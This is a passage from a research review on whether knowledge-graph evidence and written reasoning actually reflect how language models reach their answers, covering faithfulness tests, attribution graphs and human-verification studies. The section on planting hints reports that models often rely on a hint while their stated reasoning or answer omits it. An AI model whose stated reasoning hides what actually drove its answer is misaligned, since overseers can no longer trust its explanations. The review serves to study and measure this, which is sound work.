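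Nguyen and colleagues also showed the models finished paths and asked whether each was valid. ChatGPT was right 90% of the time and LLaMA2 78%, which they take as a sign that the models can recognize valid reasoning. But three of the four types of path were invalid, so always answering "no" would have scored 75%. LLaMA2 accepted only 19% of the valid paths.

### Newer tests of right answers with wrong reasoning

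These models date from 2023, but tests have found the same problem in newer small models. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) scored 10,734 pieces of reasoning from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Depending on the model, 50% to 69% of correct answers came with reasoning that scored below 0.8, the paper's cut-off for flawed reasoning. The share was highest on HotpotQA, which depends on factual knowledge. A different cut-off would change these figures, and longer reasoning has more chances to contain an error.

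Hernandez, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Path Matters*, avoided having to interpret prose. At each entity, their program lists the available triples and the model picks one or stops. The entity where it stops is the answer, so the path produces the answer. They measured how many triples they would have to add, remove or replace to turn the model's path into the reference path.

Ministral 3 8B, the best of eight small models tested on 1,504 Wikidata questions, reached a correct answer 89.4% of the time, and its paths averaged 0.36 edits from the reference paths. A program that knew the answer and took the shortest route to it averaged 1.67 edits, even though the reference paths averaged only 2.5 triples. This supports the finding of Cattaneo and colleagues that shortest paths are often the wrong evidence.

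A model's answers could improve without its paths improving. Given one solved example, Llama 3.1 8B raised its accuracy on these questions from 25.7% to 35.1%, but its paths were slightly further from the reference.

The gap between answer and evidence was larger when the model could write its answer freely. Hernandez and colleagues built a search like Think-on-Graph's, but theirs kept only one path. Ministral answered 48.3% of the questions correctly, but the path ended at a correct answer for only 30.3%. At least 37% of its correct answers therefore came with a path that did not end at a correct answer.

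### What text-overlap scores miss

A score based only on the answer cannot detect such a mismatch, or even a complete lack of evidence. If the reference answer is "France uses the euro", a system that writes this sentence and cites both Paris triples gets full marks for word overlap, and so does a system that writes it from memory with no evidence.

According to Nasir and colleagues, Ahmad and Khan found that two standard overlap scores, BLEU and ROUGE, correlated only weakly with how well the graph supported the answers. When Ahmad and Khan turned off graph retrieval, the scores held up even though the traceable evidence was gone. Nasir and colleagues don't give the correlations, so it is unclear how weak they were.

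The problem extends beyond word overlap. TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues' model often answered correctly after a failed search, and they recommend scoring the retrieved evidence before looking at the answer.

### Planting hints and changing steps

To test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, researchers plant a hint in the prompt or interfere with the reasoning itself. For the Paris question, a hint test could run as follows:

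1. The model answers "euro" without a hint.
2. A researcher adds "A professor thinks the answer is the French franc" and asks again.
3. If the answer changes to "French franc", the hint probably caused the change. The researcher then checks whether the reasoning mentions the professor.

Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models often follow such cues and give other reasons for their answers. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues removed steps from the reasoning or made the model answer early, to test whether it needed them. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites both studies as evidence that written reasoning can be unfaithful, and notes that the problem may be worse in larger models.

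In 2025, Anthropic researchers measured how often reasoning models, which write at length before answering, mentioned a hint they had relied on. The rate was often below 20%, a result that *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites in its review of the evidence.

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and *Lie to Me* (2026) examined the two separately. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93.0% of its thinking and in none of its answers. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the figures were 97.8% and 5.3%. Systems such as MindMap show their evidence as part of the answer, so a reader who sees only the answer and its triples could miss an influence that the model acknowledged in its thinking.

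The overall faithfulness rate in that study depends heavily on the classifier. An LLM judge classified 69.7% of the reasoning as faithful, and another classifier put it at 82.6%. Their rates differed by 43 points on hints that appeal to a model's tendency to agree with the user. Both overall rates are much higher than Anthropic's, but the models and graders were different, so the gap isn't good evidence that reasoning has become more faithful.

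A hint test measures only the influence of the hint that the researcher planted. Changing the reasoning tests the steps more directly. A researcher could replace "France uses the euro" with "France uses the rupee" in the model's reasoning and let it continue. If it answers "rupee", the step mattered, but if it answers "euro", the step may have been unnecessary or the model may have corrected the mistake. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) avoids planting errors by cutting the reasoning off at successive points and measuring how confident the model already is in its answer.

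In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) tested whether reasoning steps affect the answer by editing their text and by activation patching, which changes the model's internal state while it processes a step. They chose changes that would lead to a predictable new answer if the step mattered. Text editing suggested that the steps were faithful in 88.2% of cases. Activation patching on the same items gave about 77%, which is 11.4 points lower, and the gap reached 20 points on the easiest items. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the patching figure was 54.8% overall, falling from 68% on two-hop problems to 30% on six-hop ones.

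*Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites some research finding that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. The same seems to be true of graph evidence. Models depended on the graph for questions about invented drugs, but could answer most questions about real medicine without it.

### Which tests evidence graphs have faced

Evidence graphs have been through only some of these tests:

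| Test | Closest experiment on an evidence graph |
|---|---|
| Change a fact | Dell'Oro, and Pham and colleagues, changed the answer in the supplied graph |
| Remove a fact | Balanos and colleagues removed parts of a path one at a time |
| Plant a hint | None of the studies from MindMap to KG-Guard |
| Edit the evidence that the model itself wrote | None of these studies |
| Patch activations while the model reads a triple | None of these studies |

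The experiments in the first two rows change the input. They show whether a model uses the graph it receives, but the model might still cite triples other than the ones it used.

A hint test, which runs the same question with and without a hint in the prompt, would show how often a model takes its answer from the hint but cites triples as evidence. Suppose the Paris graph lacks the currency triple and the prompt includes a professor's opinion that the answer is the euro. A model might answer "euro" and cite (Paris, capital of, France) and (France, member of, European Union). Both triples would pass a lookup, but neither would show that the answer came from the professor.

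When a model writes its citations before its answer, as in one of Canedo's experiments, a researcher can edit them before the model finishes. For example, the researcher could change "euro" to "French franc" in the citation and leave the supplied graph alone. An answer of "French franc" would show that the citation mattered, but "euro" would be harder to interpret because the correct triple would still be in the prompt.

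### What triples show and what prose can express

Triples make gaps easy to find. In the cruzado example, a program can detect that the path never reaches the real without having any knowledge of currencies built in, whereas a person reading ChatGPT's two sentences could easily supply the missing fact without noticing. Triples also make evidence easy to compare, because two systems that cite the same triple cite the same claim.

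Many justifications don't fit into a chain of triples. "Slovakia or Slovenia uses the euro, and possibly both" contains an alternative and some doubt. "None of these countries uses the franc" is a claim about an absence, and a graph with no such triple may be incomplete. "The other three options are impossible, so it must be the fourth" depends on how the claims relate to each other. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a complete graph and one triple per step, and that a knowledge graph can't easily check mathematical or logical reasoning.

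An argument map is a compromise between a chain-of-thought rationale and an evidence graph. Its nodes hold whole statements, and its edges show which statements support or oppose others. It can therefore represent how three options were eliminated, but a program cannot check each node by looking up a triple.

Combining chain-of-thought rationales with evidence graphs doesn't necessarily improve answers. Canedo gave models a graph and asked them to reason step by step, which often helps. Here it lowered F1 slightly compared with the ordinary prompt, by 0.020 on two-hop questions and 0.043 on three-hop questions.

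### A graph of influence between sentences

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, don't ask the model for a graph. Their method, CAGE, calculates one from the model's behaviour. The nodes are the sentences of the prompt and of the response, and an edge shows how much an earlier sentence influenced a later one. (These are not the attribution graphs of circuit tracing.)

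CAGE starts from an existing method of measuring how much one sentence directly influences a later one. The simplest such method blanks out a sentence and records how much less likely the later sentence becomes. CAGE then sets negative influences to zero and scales the rest so that the influences on each generated sentence add up to 1.

Suppose the prompt states that Paris is the capital of France and that France uses the euro. The model writes "The country is France" and then "The answer is the euro". The direct influences might be:

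| Generated sentence | From the capital fact | From the currency fact | From "The country is France" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The country is France" | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| "The answer is the euro" | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Earlier methods count only direct influence, so the capital fact would seem to matter little to the answer. CAGE adds the influence that passes through the intermediate sentence:

influence of the capital fact = 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.46

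influence of the currency fact = 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.54

For a text of any length, if *A* is the table of direct influences and *I* is the identity matrix, the table of total influences is

Y = A(I − A)⁻¹

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE's ranking of prompt sentences by removing the sentences one after another, starting with the highest-ranked, and tracking the probability of the original output. If the ranking is good, the probability falls quickly, so a smaller area under the probability curve is better. They used four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, three kinds of task and five ways of measuring direct influence.

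CAGE had the smaller area in all 80 comparisons in the main results. The improvement averaged 16% on arithmetic problems and 11% on the other two tasks, which were repeating facts from a list and answering multi-step questions about long texts. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.184 against 0.185. In a separate test, Walker and Ewetz added irrelevant sentences to the arithmetic problems and measured how evenly CAGE spread its scores over the relevant ones. CAGE beat the direct methods in 17 of 20 comparisons, but its best score was only 0.635 out of 1.

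Because these tests remove sentences from the prompt, not from the model's reasoning, they support CAGE's ranking of the prompt sentences better than they support any particular edge between two reasoning steps. Walker and Ewetz call the graph a structured abstraction, not a direct account of the model's internal computation.

Another problem is that CAGE scales the influences to add up to 1, so the text gets all the credit even if the model recalled the answer from memory. A fact in the prompt that barely affected the answer could still get a high score if nothing else in the text affected the answer more. The scores can rank the supplied facts, but they can't show how much the model relied on them altogether.

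### Whether people catch more errors with a graph

In the ConceptNet experiment, people rated graph paths for readability and relevance, but it is more useful to test whether readers notice when a justification is wrong. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) did this with 125 university students in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. Each student saw ten solutions to school arithmetic problems, nine of them with a planted error, in one of four formats. The students judged whether each solution was correct and, if not, named the faulty step.

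| Format | Correct judgements | Faulty step found | Average time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

The graph clearly beat plain text, but the three interactive formats did not differ to a statistically significant degree in correct judgements. The interactive text also had coloured highlights, a summary and buttons for moving through the steps, so much of the benefit may come from those features. No two formats differed significantly in time.

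A student who called every solution wrong would have judged 90% of them correctly, more than the average in any group, so finding the faulty step is the better measure. The paper reports the same test statistic for judgements, faulty steps and time, which is probably an error, although the separate comparisons between formats have different statistics.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared graphs with text more closely in *Graphionale*. They had GPT-5.4 write an argument map for each question and presented the same content either as an interactive graph or as organized text. The 204 participants answered each question, read the justification and could then change their answer. Five of the 15 justifications each person saw argued for a wrong answer. One set of participants solved verbal logic puzzles, and another solved visual pattern puzzles.

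On hard verbal puzzles, people with the graph were 20 percentage points less likely to follow a wrong justification and 18 points more likely to replace it with the right answer. The study found no benefit on easy verbal puzzles, but each participant saw only one wrong justification among those, so it could have missed a modest effect. On visual puzzles, the graph reduced successful corrections by 23 points and made people reject more correct justifications. Wang and colleagues suggest that an abstract graph forces people to translate shapes into statements and back.

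Participants were less satisfied with the graph on the verbal puzzles, where it helped, and more satisfied with it on the visual puzzles, where it hurt. Asking users which format they prefer is therefore a poor way to choose one. On the verbal puzzles, the graph seemed to help mainly people who enjoy effortful thinking.

Unlike the two experiments above, *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems* (Li, Appleby and colleagues, 2025) used facts retrieved from a knowledge graph. It studied 14 practitioners using LinkQ, a system that turns a question into a database query and draws the query as a graph. The tasks deliberately included questions that LinkQ gets wrong. Even experts tended to trust wrong results, especially when the drawn query matched their own idea of how to search. Some made up reasons why an obviously wrong answer might be right. The study had no group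 that saw only text, so it can't show that the drawings caused this trust.

In a smaller study, *VArify* (2026) observed six sessions with a tool that lets people compare answers about food science with retrieved graph evidence. When a claim was missing from the graph, participants used their own expertise to decide whether the answer or the graph was at fault. This is sensible when a graph is incomplete, but it means that missing evidence is a weak warning for readers who don't know the subject.

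A controlled comparison would show people the same retrieved facts in different displays and count the errors they catch. Nasir and colleagues have prepared a 12-task study of this kind for their financial graph but have not yet run it with participants.
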